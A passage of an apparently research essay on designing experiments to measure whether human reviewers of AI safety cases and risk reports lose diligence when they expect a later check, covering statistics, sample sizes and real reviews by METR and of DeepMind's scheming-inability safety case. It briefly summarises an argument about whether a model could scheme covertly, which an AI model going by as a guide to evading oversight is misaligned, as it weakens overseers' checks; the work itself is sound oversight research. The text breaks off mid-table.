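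People who drop out cause a similar problem. The BMJ reviewers who did only the first review found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, while those who carried on found 2.67. If careless reviewers were more likely to leave B than A, B would look better than it was.

### Measuring effort

Catching flaws is the result of diligence, not diligence itself. If reviewers work on a platform that the organisers provide, it can record several more direct signs of effort: 

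- the time they spend actively working
- the files they open, and how long each stays on the screen
- the transcripts they read to the end
- the tests they rerun
- the questions they send to the developer.

The questions reviewers ask are worth counting, because METR sent Anthropic more than two dozen requests for clarification about the Opus 4.6 report. Someone who doesn't know which condition a reviewer is in can play the developer and answer the questions from a prepared script.

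These measures are useful only if reviewers are free to stop when they choose. The organisers should pay a flat fee and set a generous deadline. A fixed 90-minute session would hide any difference in how long reviewers would choose to spend.

Review time is the easiest thing to measure, but it varies widely between reviewers. In the BMJ trial, reviews took an average of 117 minutes in the trained groups and 109 in the control group, with standard deviations of around 70 minutes, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. If expecting a later check cut review time by a fifth, the difference would be about 22 minutes, less than a third of a standard deviation, so only a large experiment would reliably detect it.

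Time spent is also a weak measure of how well people review. After training, the BMJ reviewers found about one more major error than the control group without taking longer. Time and coverage can also look normal when people pay less attention, as they did for the students who inspected circuit boards that a robot had already checked.

Rerunning a test is better evidence, because hardly anyone does it without a reason. But many careful reviewers will rerun nothing, so most counts will be zero. Reading transcripts is probably the best compromise, because there are plenty of them and the work is dull enough that a reviewer might leave it to the next team.

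The organisers should announce their main measure in advance. Five measures and three comparisons give 15 chances to find a difference, so one could easily look significant by luck even if the conditions had no effect.

### Why the catch rate can mislead

Suppose a reviewer in condition A catches 70% of the seeded flaws and raises false alarms on 10% of the sound passages, while a reviewer in condition B catches 55% and raises false alarms on 4%. Loafing could explain the second reviewer's lower catch rate, but because they also raised fewer false alarms, they may have looked just as hard and reported less.

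This is likely to happen, because the conditions give reviewers different reasons to speak up. In B, someone with a slight doubt about a test might leave it for the second team. In C, the same person might report every doubt, since a false alarm is less embarrassing than a miss. An experiment by Chelate and Heuer, cited in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), shows how misleading a catch rate can be. The AI reviewers caught planted flaws almost every time, but also objected to between 17% and 50% of the correct scripts.

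Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, distinguishes between a reviewer's ability to tell flawed passages from sound ones and their willingness to report. It assumes that each passage arouses some level of suspicion, and that the reviewer reports every passage above a certain threshold. Flawed passages arouse more suspicion on average, but some sound passages arouse more than some flawed ones. In the simplest version, suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for each kind of passage.

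Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. If H is the catch rate and F is the false-alarm rate, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.7) is 0.52 and z(0.1) is −1.28. A reviewer who can't tell flawed passages from sound ones reports both equally often, so their d′ is 0.

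A second number, the criterion, shows how much suspicion a reviewer needs before reporting:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

A higher c means a more reluctant reviewer. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* notes that people can adjust this threshold to suit the payoffs, and the three conditions might lead reviewers to do so.

The first reviewer's d′ is 0.52 + 1.28, or about 1.8, and the second's is 0.13 + 1.75, or about 1.9. The second reviewer is no worse at telling good passages from bad, and may be slightly better. If the first reviewer became cautious enough about flagging to flag only 4% of sound passages, they would catch about 52% of the flaws.

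Skipping part of the package has a different effect. Suppose the first reviewer skips just over a fifth of the passages and reads the rest as carefully as before. They now catch 55% of the flaws, like the second reviewer, but their false alarms fall only to about 8%:

| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 70% | 10% | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Second reviewer, who reports less | 55% | 4% | 1.9 | 0.8 |
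| First reviewer after skipping a fifth of the package | 55% | 8% | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Skipping passages lowers d′ and also raises c, because reviewers can't object to a passage they haven't read. An experimenter who looked only at c might therefore think a reviewer who skipped passages was just reluctant to object. The experimenter can check this using the record of which files each reviewer opened. If a reviewer's catch rate returns to normal when only passages in those files are counted, the reviewer was skipping.

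The catch rate is still the figure that matters for safety, because an unreported flaw puts the public at the same risk whether or not the reviewer saw it. But failing to report flaws and failing to notice them have different remedies. Reviewers who report too little may only need an instruction to write down every doubt, while those who skip passages need a reason to read them. To help tell the two apart, the organisers can ask all reviewers to keep a private list of things they noticed but decided not to report, and collect the lists at the end.

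### Counting false alarms

Calculating d′ requires a false-alarm rate, but there is no natural way to count the opportunities for a false alarm in a release package. A reviewer who raises three mistaken objections to a 100-page report might have had 50 or 5,000 chances to do so, depending on what counts as a chance.

A matched sound version of each flawed passage shows how often reviewers would object even without the flaw. Each of the 12 chosen passages is flawed in one copy of the package and sound in the other two. If 60% of reviewers who see the flawed version of the passage about the test set object to the flaw, and 10% of those who see the sound version make the same objection, the catch rate for that passage is 60% and the false-alarm rate is 10%. The two versions have the same subject, length and position, so reviewers who distrust all test sets will raise both rates.

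This calculation leaves out objections to the rest of the package, but the experts should still judge them. Zubeldia and colleagues sorted the objections to their clean copies into real problems, false alarms and ambiguous cases. The ambiguous category would be useful for safety arguments, since reasonable people often disagree about them.

The scorers need a strict rule for what counts as a catch. A reviewer might write that "the evaluations may suffer from contamination", which is true of almost any package. When Ebadian and colleagues checked whether a model had found a flaw, they required it to identify what had been changed, how, and why the change did harm. A reviewer should get full credit for naming the right test set and saying that it overlaps with the training data, but no credit for the general remark alone. Otherwise, reviewers in C could raise their scores by padding their reports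 with standard warnings.

Two people who don't know the reviewer's condition should score each report independently. When two scorers did this at the BMJ, their counts of major errors agreed closely (an intraclass correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement).

One package gives too few results per reviewer for a reliable d′. With four flaws, each catch moves the catch rate by 25 percentage points. A reviewer who raises no false alarms on the eight sound passages has a false-alarm rate of zero, for which z is infinitely negative. A common remedy, the log-linear correction, adds half a report to each count and one passage to each total, so zero out of 8 becomes 0.5 out of 9, or about 6%. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* uses the same correction for participants with no false alarms.

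With numbers this small, however, the result would depend largely on the correction. A probit regression fitted to all the reviewers together is better. It estimates the chance that a given reviewer objects to a given passage, allowing for differences between reviewers and between passages. It also estimates each condition's effect on d′ separately from its effect on reviewers' willingness to report.

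## How many reviewers and flaws are needed

An experiment needs more reviewers to detect a smaller effect. A fall in the catch rate from 60% to 50% is a sensible effect to plan for. If a second reviewer catches 70% of flaws whatever the first one does, that fall raises the share of flaws that both miss from 12% to 15%, which a company would want to know about. When each reviewer looks for 10 flaws, the fall equals 0.46 standard deviations, about the same as the average loafing effect of 0.44 in Karau and Williams's meta-analysis.

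### Independent judgments

Suppose first that each reviewer looks for only one flaw, so that the judgments are independent. The organisers have to choose a significance level and a power. The significance level is the chance of announcing a difference when there isn't one, and is usually set at 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a difference that exists, and is usually set at 80%. The test should be two-sided, meaning that it looks for a rise as well as a fall, because a later check could make reviewers more careful.

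If the true catch rates are p₁ and p₂, and there are n judgments in each condition, the standard error of the observed difference is

√{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}.

This is roughly how far chance moves the observed difference from the true one. The observed difference is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, chance would push the observed one below the threshold half the time. It has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger to pass the threshold 80% of the time, which makes 2.80 in all. The square of that, before rounding, is 7.85, and solving for n gives the formula in Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*:

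n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

For a fall from 60% to 50%, this is 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01, or about 385 judgments per condition. For a fall from 70% to 50%, it is 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.25) / 0.04, or about 91. Because the formula squares the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of judgments needed.

### Several flaws per reviewer

Recruiting 385 reviewers per condition is impractical, so each reviewer has to look for several flaws. But 10 judgments from one reviewer give less information than 10 from different people, because how careful a reviewer is tends to affect all of their judgments.

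The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this tendency. It is the correlation between one reviewer's results on two different flaws, and it is zero if all reviewers are equally good. If the average catch rate is 55% and ρ is 0.1, about two thirds of reviewers have an underlying catch rate between 39% and 71%.

The design effect is the factor by which this correlation increases the number of judgments needed. If each reviewer looks for m flaws, it is

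1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 10 flaws per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. This raises the number of judgments needed in each condition from 385 to about 732, which takes 74 reviewers. Detecting a fall from 70% to 50% takes 91 × 1.9 = 173 judgments, or 18 reviewers per condition.

The BMJ trial with planted errors suggests that 0.1 is a reasonable guess for the correlation. *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022) reports that the number of major errors each reviewer found, out of nine, had a standard deviation of 1.8 to 1.9. If all the reviewers had been equally good, it would have been about 1.4. The extra spread implies a correlation between 0.08 and 0.12. Release reviewers could differ more than that. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most intraclass correlations in education research lie between 0 and 0.20. At 0.2, detecting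 the 10-point fall would take 108 reviewers per condition instead of 74, so the pilot should measure the correlation.

This table gives the number of reviewers per condition when the correlation is 0.1:

| Flaws per reviewer | Fall from 60% to 50% | Fall from 70% to 50% | Fall from 70% to 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 126 | 30 | 19 |
| 10 | 74 | 18 | 12 |
| 20 | 56 | 14 | 9 |

With four flaws in a shadow package, the study would need the numbers of reviewers in the top row. To reach 10 flaws without an absurdly bad package, each reviewer would have to review two or three packages in the same condition. Going from 10 flaws to 20 helps much less than going from 4 to 10, and even with unlimited flaws per reviewer, the study would still need 39 reviewers per condition. *How Many Participants?* found a similar pattern in simulated reaction-time experiments, where a fixed number of trials usually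 gave more power when spread over more people.

The real experiment would need more reviewers than this. The formula slightly underestimates the number needed for small groups, so the organisers should add one or two reviewers to any condition with fewer than about 30. If 15% of reviewers might drop out, they should recruit 88 per condition to end up with 74. Before allowing for dropout, three conditions need 222 reviewers, compared with 148 for two. To test all three pairs of conditions while keeping the overall risk of a false positive at 5%, the organisers need about 98 per condition. They can avoid this last increase by naming one main comparison in advance.

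A small experiment with 20 reviewers per condition, about as many as Cymek had, and 10 flaws each has only about a 30% chance of detecting a true 10-point fall. The observed difference would have to reach about 14 points to be significant, so an experiment that did detect the fall would overstate it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, recommends that experiments on how much AI helps people with dangerous biological or chemical tasks make clear what they have the power to detect. Reports of small experiments on reviewers should make this clear too.

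### Putting every reviewer in both conditions

Much of the variation in the results arises because some reviewers are better than others. If every reviewer works in both conditions, the organisers can compare each person's results between the two, and these differences cancel out.

What remains is luck with particular flaws. For a reviewer who looks for 10 flaws in each condition, the variance due to luck is about 0.245 × (1 − 0.1) / 10 = 0.022 per condition, where 0.245 is the average of 0.24 and 0.25. The difference between the two conditions has twice that variance, 0.044. The number of reviewers needed is then

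7.85 × 0.044 / 0.01 ≈ 35.

If each person works in both conditions, the study needs 35 people in total, compared with 148 if each person works in only one. Each of the 35 reviews work containing 10 flaws in each condition, so the total amount of reviewing falls by about half.

This assumes that expecting a later check affects all reviewers equally. If the effect has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across reviewers, so that some drop by 20 points and others don't change, the variance rises by 0.01 and the experiment needs 43 reviewers.

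The drawback of this saving is that people who work in both conditions may carry something over from one to the other, or become suspicious about the purpose of the study, as Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2016) warn in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*. A reviewer who is told that one package will go to a second team and another will not can easily guess what the organisers are looking for. Some will then deliberately work equally hard on both, and others may keep up the pace they set on the first.

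Both reactions shrink the difference the experiment is meant to measure. If they halved it, from 10 points to 5, the experiment would need about 139 people, which would eliminate nearly all of the saving in recruitment.

A gap between packages should help. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* reports that radiology researchers often wait at least a month before showing a reader the same case again, so that the reader won't remember it. Remembering cases isn't a problem when the packages are different, but a month might also weaken reviewers' memory of the earlier instructions.

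The organisers can also check for carry-over by comparing the conditions on only the first package each reviewer did. This comparison is fair because the order is random and each reviewer has seen only one set of instructions at that point. With 17 or 18 people per condition, it can detect only a large effect, but a big difference on the first package that vanished on the second would strongly suggest carry-over.

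### Why the flaws are a sample too

The organisers want to learn about flaws in general, not just the ones they planted. Expecting a later check might lower the detection rate by 20 percentage points for a mis-scored transcript, which takes hours of dull reading to find, but not at all for a number that contradicts the summary. An experiment with too many flaws like the mis-scored transcript would overstate the average effect, and one with too few would understate it.

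Reviewers and flaws are both random factors, meaning that the experiment uses a sample of each and the researchers want to generalise beyond those samples. The two factors are crossed if every reviewer looks for every flaw, or partly crossed if each reviewer gets only some of the flaws.

To see what this does to the calculation, suppose that the effect of a later check varies between flaws with a standard deviation of 10 points. There are n reviewers per condition, each looking for 10 flaws, and K different flaws in the whole experiment. If each flaw appears equally often in both conditions, the squared standard error of the difference, in percentage points, is about

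931/n + 100/K.

The first term is the uncertainty from the reviewers, including the design effect. The second is the uncertainty from the flaws. More reviewers shrink the first term but leave the second unchanged. This is how likely the experiment is to detect an average fall of 10 points:

| Different flaws in the experiment | 74 reviewers per condition | 300 reviewers per condition | Unlimited reviewers |
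|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 73% | 80% |
| 20 | 66% | 93% | 99% |
| 36 | 72% | 98% | Over 99% |

With 10 flaws, even an unlimited number of reviewers would only bring an experiment's power to 80%. With four, power could not exceed about 29% however many reviewers took part. The 36 flaws in the three proposed packages are enough, but the organisers would need roughly 94 reviewers per condition, instead of 74, to get back to 80%.

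Judd and colleagues show that this problem is common in psychology, citing a meta-analysis in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 items to judge. They also show that ignoring the sampling of items makes false positives more common. Suppose that expecting a later check makes no difference on average, but helps reviewers find some flaws and hinders them with others. Suppose also that the organisers plant 10 flaws and compare only the reviewers' total scores. With 74 reviewers per condition, about 14% of such experiments would report a significant effect, instead of the intended 5%. With 300 per condition, about 34% would, because more reviewers give a more precise estimate of the effect on those particular 10 flaws.

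Every flaw should appear in every condition, for the same reason that the packages rotate. Differences in the flaws' average difficulty then cancel out, leaving only variation in how much the instructions change each flaw's catch rate.

Giving different reviewers different flaws lets an experiment include more flaws without adding to anyone's work. Judd and colleagues give the example of 30 people who each judge 15 items. The experiment has 15 items if everyone judges the same ones, but 45 if the researchers divide the people into three groups of 10 and give each group its own set. The same approach would suit release review, where building another package is hard but getting each reviewer to read more packages is even harder.

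Radiology studies also have to sample both readers and cases, and they often use few specialists and many cases. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* recommends at least four readers if the results are meant to apply to other readers, and *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* had 17 radiologists and 500 cases. Release reviewers may need days to read the package around each handful of planted flaws, so they can't work through hundreds of them.

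### A model of every judgment

The analysis should use every judgment separately, not only each reviewer's total. A mixed-effects logistic model does this. It is a close relative of the probit regression used to separate sensitivity from willingness to report, but it looks only at the flawed passages and estimates the catch rate. If p is the chance that reviewer i catches flaw j, the model is

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁x + uᵢ + vᵢx + wⱼ + tⱼx.

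The left side is the log-odds of a catch, which is zero when p is 50% and rises as p rises. On the right, x is ½ if the reviewer expects a later check and −½ if not. The other terms have these meanings:

- β₀ is the average log-odds of a catch, halfway between the two conditions.
- β₁ is the effect of expecting a later check, for a typical reviewer and flaw. A fall from 60% to 50% corresponds to about −0.41.
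- uᵢ is how much better or worse than average reviewer i is.
- vᵢ is how far reviewer i's response to a later check differs from the average response.
- wⱼ is how easy flaw j is to find.
- tⱼ is how far the effect of a later check on flaw j differs from its average effect.

A mixed model combines fixed effects (here, the two βs) with random effects (the other four terms). It treats each random effect as a draw from a bell curve centred on zero and estimates the curve's width. If each reviewer works in only one condition, nobody can observe how that reviewer would have responded to the other, so the model must leave out vᵢ.

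Software sometimes fails to fit all the random effects, so researchers drop some. In *Word superiority and sentence superiority effects in post-cued letter-in-string identification*, a reading experiment, the fullest model that worked allowed the effect of condition to vary between participants but not between items. For release review, the organisers should be reluctant to drop tⱼ, because without it the model ignores the variation between flaws that limits the experiment's power.

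The best way to check the whole plan is to simulate it. The organisers choose plausible values for every term in the model, generate the results of a thousand experiments by computer, fit the model to each, and count how many detect the effect. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* suggests simulation for small samples, where the simple design-effect formula is less reliable. *Confirmation bias* (2025), an experiment on overseeing AI answers, used simulation to estimate that 106 people answering 48 questions each would give 90% power to detect an improvement of about 8%. Its participants were freelancers, who are much easier to find than people qualified to review a model's safety case.

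### Does the second review still help?

A company may want to know whether reviewers slacken so much that two catch no more flaws than one working alone, more than whether they slacken at all. If a lone reviewer would catch 70% of flaws, this happens when each of two independent reviewers catches only about 45%. A fall that large can be detected with few reviewers. The formula gives 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.2475) / 0.0625, or 58 independent judgments. With the design effect of 1.9 and 10 flaws each, that is 12 reviewers per condition.

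One organisation could run an experiment of that size, but it would give a clear answer only if the effect were very large or close to zero. Suppose the 12 reviewers who expected a later check caught 60% of flaws and the other 12 caught 70%. The 95% interval for the difference would run from a fall of about 28 percentage points to a gain of about 8, so the organisers couldn't conclude that reviewers had slackened or rule out a fall of 25 points.

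The experiment needs about 24 reviewers per condition to show that a fall is smaller than 25 points when it is really 10. The organisers would use a one-sided test, because they only need to know whether the fall is too large. This lowers the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 1.64, and the difference to detect is now the 15 points between the true fall and the 25-point limit.

### Showing that a later check does little harm

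If the experiment finds no significant difference, that does not show that a later check is harmless. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, calls it a common mistake to infer no effect from a non-significant result, and recommends testing directly whether the effect is too small to matter. An experiment can show that a difference is probably smaller than some limit, but not that it is exactly zero.

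The organisers have to set the limit in advance, based on the smallest effect they would care about. In medicine, this can come from patients. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain measured on a 100-millimetre scale, where patients say they feel slightly better after a change of 9 millimetres. For release review, the organisers could work backward from the share of flaws that would reach the public.

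Suppose they set the limits at 10 percentage points in either direction. They then run two one-sided tests, one to reject a fall of 10 points or more and the other to reject a gain of 10 points or more. If both tests reject those changes, they conclude that the effect lies within the limits. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −10 and +10.

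If the true catch rate is 60% in both conditions, 80% power requires about 79 reviewers per condition with 10 flaws each. A company that cares only about a fall in the catch rate can skip the test for a rise and use 57 per condition. Tightening the limits to 5 points would increase the number from 79 to 313, so showing that a later check has almost no effect would take many more reviewers than showing that it has no large effect. These numbers assume that the effect is the same for all flaws, and would be higher if it varied.

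### Stopping early

If the effect is larger than expected, the organisers could save money by stopping early. But they can't simply stop at the first significant difference, because repeated checks raise the chance of a false positive. With five equally spaced checks, each at the 5% level, that chance rises to about 14%.

Sequential analysis avoids this by making each check stricter. One standard plan checks the results halfway through and at the end, using a significance level of about 2.9% for each check to keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. To detect the 10-point fall, the experiment would need up to 83 reviewers per condition instead of 74. But if the true fall is 10 points, the experiment has a 46% chance of stopping halfway, so it would use about 63 reviewers per condition on average.

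The organisers have to fix the plan before the first review, and only the person doing the interim analysis should see the results. A reviewer who heard that the first half showed loafing might behave differently in the second. Experiments that stop early also tend to overestimate the effect, because they are more likely to stop when chance has made it look large. A company that wants a good estimate of the effect's size, and not just its direction, should run the experiment to the end.

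### Pooling across companies

A single company is unlikely to have 148 people who are qualified to review a safety case and have time for an experiment. The six companies due to hire external auditors by the end of December 2026 could run the experiment together. Each would need about 13 reviewers per condition, or 26 in all.

Each company should assign its own reviewers to the two conditions at random, and the analysis should compare reviewers with colleagues at the same company. Differences in skill between companies then can't bias the result. Assigning whole companies to conditions, three to each, would be much less efficient. If 5% of the variation in reviewers' scores came from differences between companies, and each company supplied 25 reviewers, the second design effect would be 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2. Each condition would need 163 reviewers from at least seven companies.

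The drawback of mixing conditions within a company is that colleagues may discuss the review with each other. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that participants who know each other may share information about the task. A reviewer might learn from a colleague where the flaws are, or find out that other people got different instructions. The organisers can ask reviewers not to discuss the task and have everyone at a company review the same package in the same week, but they can't completely prevent reviewers from sharing information.

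Thirteen reviewers per condition at each of the six companies give about 80% power if the analysis treats those companies as the only ones of interest. If the organisers want to generalise to other AI companies, the companies become a third random factor, and six is a small sample. If the true effect varies between companies with a standard deviation of 5 points, perhaps because some have stricter managers, a simple test on the six companies' results would have only about 50% power to detect an average fall of 10 points.

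The companies should also share their packages. If each company built and used only its own, and the effect differed between companies, the organisers couldn't tell whether the reviewers or the flaws caused the difference. The packages describe invented models, so sharing them needn't reveal any secrets. If each company contributed one package with 12 flaws, the experiment would have 72 different flaws, twice as many as in the original plan.

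## Whether results would carry over to real AI review teams

An experiment with enough reviewers and flaws to find could still mislead if its task is too unlike a real review. In the laboratory studies of first checkers, people searched images for an hour or two and knew very little about who would check after them. Release reviewers spend days or months on open-ended work, often know who will follow them, and have reputations to protect.

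### Four person-months on one safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how a review of this sort is done. Google DeepMind had published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation, and used test results to argue that Gemini did not have both.

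Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. They saw no unpublished engineering documents. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts. The team then divided the work of checking the logic, weighing the evidence and looking for counterexamples. Two members took one branch of the argument each and then criticised each other's work, so there were later checks even within the team.

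Some of the problems Barrett and colleagues found took a lot of digging. DeepMind had claimed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and had labelled the support for this "threat modelling and examples". Barrett and colleagues looked for both and found only a short paragraph of analogy. They also found a counterexample, the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone acting stealthily. Other problems were omissions. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or said whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google.

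Someone searching a mammogram for the letter E can tell when they have looked everywhere, but a release reviewer can always follow another citation. Effort can therefore vary more in a release review, and stopping is easier to justify. The lack of loafing in visual searches is thus only weak evidence that release reviewers won't loaf.

On the other hand, Barrett and colleagues say that many of their concerns were evident from the first reading, at least once they had pooled their notes. Members with more experience of AI and safety work spotted more of them. If experts see most of the big problems in the first few days, reduced effort later may weaken the review less than one would expect from the hours lost.

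Expecting a second team could still affect how far reviewers pursue their doubts. At the end of the project, the team went back to its first list of doubts and found a few significant points that nobody had developed. One was DeepMind's assumption that a model either can scheme or can't, with nothing in between. A reviewer who expected a second team might well leave points like that for it to pursue. An experiment should therefore score how far reviewers investigated each doubt, as well as whether they noted it.

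Real reviewers also work in teams, while the basic experiment tests individuals. Suppose six people each read a whole package and independently catch 30% of the flaws. Together they catch 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. If each catches only 20%, the team catches 74%, a loss of 14 percentage points when each member loses 10. If they divide the package so that only one person reads each part, the team loses the same 10 points as its members. Teammates tend to miss the same things, so the real figures would differ, but working in a team doesn't necessarily protect a review against loafing.

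### Reviewers who know one another

Few people review AI models, and their names are often public. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) named the two internal reviewers, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, so anyone could compare their work with METR's. During the Opus 4.6 review, METR and Anthropic staff discussed the report in a shared Slack channel and in comments on the draft.

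Some outside reviewers also return for later reports. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of a later report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Jurkovic and Barnes had already worked on the Opus 4.6 review. An internal reviewer who overlooks something may hear about it from people they will deal with for years. A later check should therefore motivate careful work more than it did for laboratory volunteers, whose supposed partners were mostly strangers.

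But reviewers who know which team will check their work also know how closely it will look. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and used only Anthropic's internal report. Five days before they published it, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to get access like an employee's. An internal reviewer who expects a team with that much access could reasonably relax more than one who expects a team that will read only the report, or could be more afraid of the check. Results from an experiment with one kind of later check might not hold for the other.

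The last reviewer's work may be hard for anyone else to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Public readers can't repeat the assessment, so publication was a much weaker later check than it would have been with all the evidence.

### Which way an artificial setting biases the result

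Most people try harder when they feel watched. This should raise catch rates in every group, but most in a group that would otherwise have tried less hard. If expecting a later check makes reviewers less careful at work, an experiment in which they feel watched will therefore underestimate the effect.

Suspecting planted flaws probably has a similar effect, and airport security shows how easily people come to suspect a test. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tests its screeners by having people try to smuggle dummy weapons and explosives past them. In 2019 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that screeners did worse when a contractor repeated the tests that local airport staff had been running. The TSA concluded that its earlier results had probably made screeners look better than they were, partly because local staff had trouble keeping the tests secret.

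TSA officials told GAO that once screeners at one checkpoint know about a test, officials can't reliably keep the news from reaching the others. Inspectors from headquarters now test several checkpoints at the same time and leave after the first round. Release reviewers may spread the word even faster. Suspicion will raise the catch rate. It will probably also shrink the difference between groups, because a reviewer who is hunting for planted flaws has a reason to look carefully whether or not anyone else reads the package.

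Planted flaws may also be more common or more obvious than natural ones. Frequent flaws keep reviewers alert, and even careless reviewers catch obvious ones, so both could hide a drop in diligence. But the experiment would exaggerate the drop if too many of its flaws, like the mis-scored transcripts, took hours of dull reading to find.

Real reviewers often have to hurry. METR submitted its updated review of the Opus 4.6 report a day after receiving the revised version, though it had already spent two weeks on the earlier one. Barrett and colleagues expect developers under commercial pressure to want quick reviews, and don't know whether a review could be done faster than theirs. A reviewer who has to skip something will be tempted to skip whatever the next team is likely to cover. An experiment with a generous deadline may therefore underestimate how much less carefully reviewers work when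 they expect later checks.

A very tight deadline could have the opposite effect on some measures. If all the reviewers have to work the whole time, none of them can put in fewer hours, so expecting a later check can change only what they choose to read. The organisers could give half the reviewers in each group a generous deadline and the other half a realistic one, to see whether the effect of expecting a check differs.

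Reviewers' beliefs about later stages can bias the result in either direction. Those who have always worked in a sequence may not believe that their verdict is final, which would shrink the difference between groups. But the organisers might promise a better second team than reviewers are used to. Suppose that, in the model of the reviewer's stake, a reviewer loses 100 for a flaw that escapes and 20 for one that a later stage catches. A later stage that catches 70% of flaws then lowers the reviewer's best catch rate from 70% to 32%. If reviewers at work expect only a quick read that catches 10%, the rate falls only to 67%. An experiment that promised the better team would greatly exaggerate the drop in catch rate.

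To avoid this, the organisers could survey working reviewers well before the experiment about how likely the next stage is to catch a flaw they miss. They could then choose a second team that is about that likely to catch missed flaws, and describe it accurately.

### Scoring may restore the effort

The hardest problem is that measuring diligence may change it. In a real review, people sign their work, but nobody knows which flaws they missed. An experimenter who plants the flaws does know, which gives participants a reason to be careful that they lack in their jobs. In Cymek's 2018 experiment, loafing disappeared when people expected individual feedback.

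The model of the reviewer's stake shows how large this effect could be. Keep the same costs and a later stage that catches 70% of flaws, and suppose that being scored adds a further cost to every miss, whether or not the later stage catches it:

| Cost that scoring adds to a miss | Catch rate with no later check | Catch rate with a later check | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 32% | 38 points |
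| 50 | 80% | 68% | 12 points |
| 200 | 90% | 88% | 2 points |

The later check is the same in every row. It would more than halve the catch rate in ordinary work, but an experimenter who saw only the bottom row would conclude that it does almost no harm.

Making participants anonymous, as Bertović did, doesn't solve this, because it removes the responsibility that comes with signing a review as well as the fear of a bad score. The organisers need reviewers who sign their reports but don't expect a personal score. They could hide names from whoever counts the misses and promise to report only group totals. This would work for comparing reviewers who have the final verdict with those who expect a blinded second review. It can't work in the condition where reviewers learn what they missed, because that feedback is what the organisers want to test.

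The organisers could also vary the scoring, telling half of the reviewers in each group that they will get a personal score and the other half that nobody will. Suppose the later check lowers the catch rate by 3 points among people who expect a score and by 13 among those who don't. Scoring would then be hiding most of the loss. If the two figures were about the same, there would be less reason to worry that scoring distorts the result.

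Unfortunately, this takes far more people. The organisers would be comparing two differences, each based on half of the reviewers, which doubles the standard error. Detecting a 10-point gap between the differences would take 592 reviewers, four times the 148 needed to detect a 10-point effect. There probably aren't that many qualified release reviewers available, so the organisers would have to use students.

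### An error test inside real recruitment

*There must be an error here!* (Ferman and Finamor, 2025) tested error detection in a setting that mattered to the participants, who were applying for research jobs and fellowships at the World Bank. The applicants analysed data from a fictional trial of a teaching programme. Missing test scores appeared in the data as 99, as the notes explained, and anyone who forgot to remove these values got a wrong estimate of the programme's effect.

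Ferman and Finamor randomly varied whether this mistake first made the programme look harmful or helpful. The harmful result was surprising because applicants had just read about six successful programmes. Among the 788 applicants in the main analysis, only 7.8% of those who saw the expected, helpful result noticed the mistake. The surprising result raised detection by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, or nearly a fifth (p = 0.051).

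The experiment didn't vary later checks, but its design would be useful for a study that did. Applicants already had a reason to do the task well. They could decline to share their data without affecting their application, and 135 of the 1,171 who started did. To keep the random assignment from giving anyone an unfair advantage, Ferman and Finamor had applicants work through two similar questions, one with a surprising result and one without, and let them revise all their answers at the end. The researchers analysed the first answers, while the recruiters used only the final ones. Final scores did not differ significantly between the groups.

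An AI company could build a similar test into the training of new reviewers. Each trainee would review a practice package, and the company would tell a random half that a colleague would review it next. But the company shouldn't copy the chance to revise that Ferman and Finamor's applicants had. The applicants knew about it in advance, and a second chance is itself a kind of later check, even if people are checking their own work. It would be fairer to grade trainees only against others who had received the same instructions.

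The low detection rate also makes a drop in effort very hard to detect. In the model of effort used to choose the difficulty of planted flaws, cutting effort by a fifth lowers a catch rate of 7.8% by only about 1.5 points. Job applicants know that somebody is judging them, so a test during recruitment or training still has the problem with scoring.

### Four possible settings

The experiment could use students, paid experts or a company's own review team. The team could review a shadow package or a model that the company is about to release.

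| Setting | Realism | Control | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
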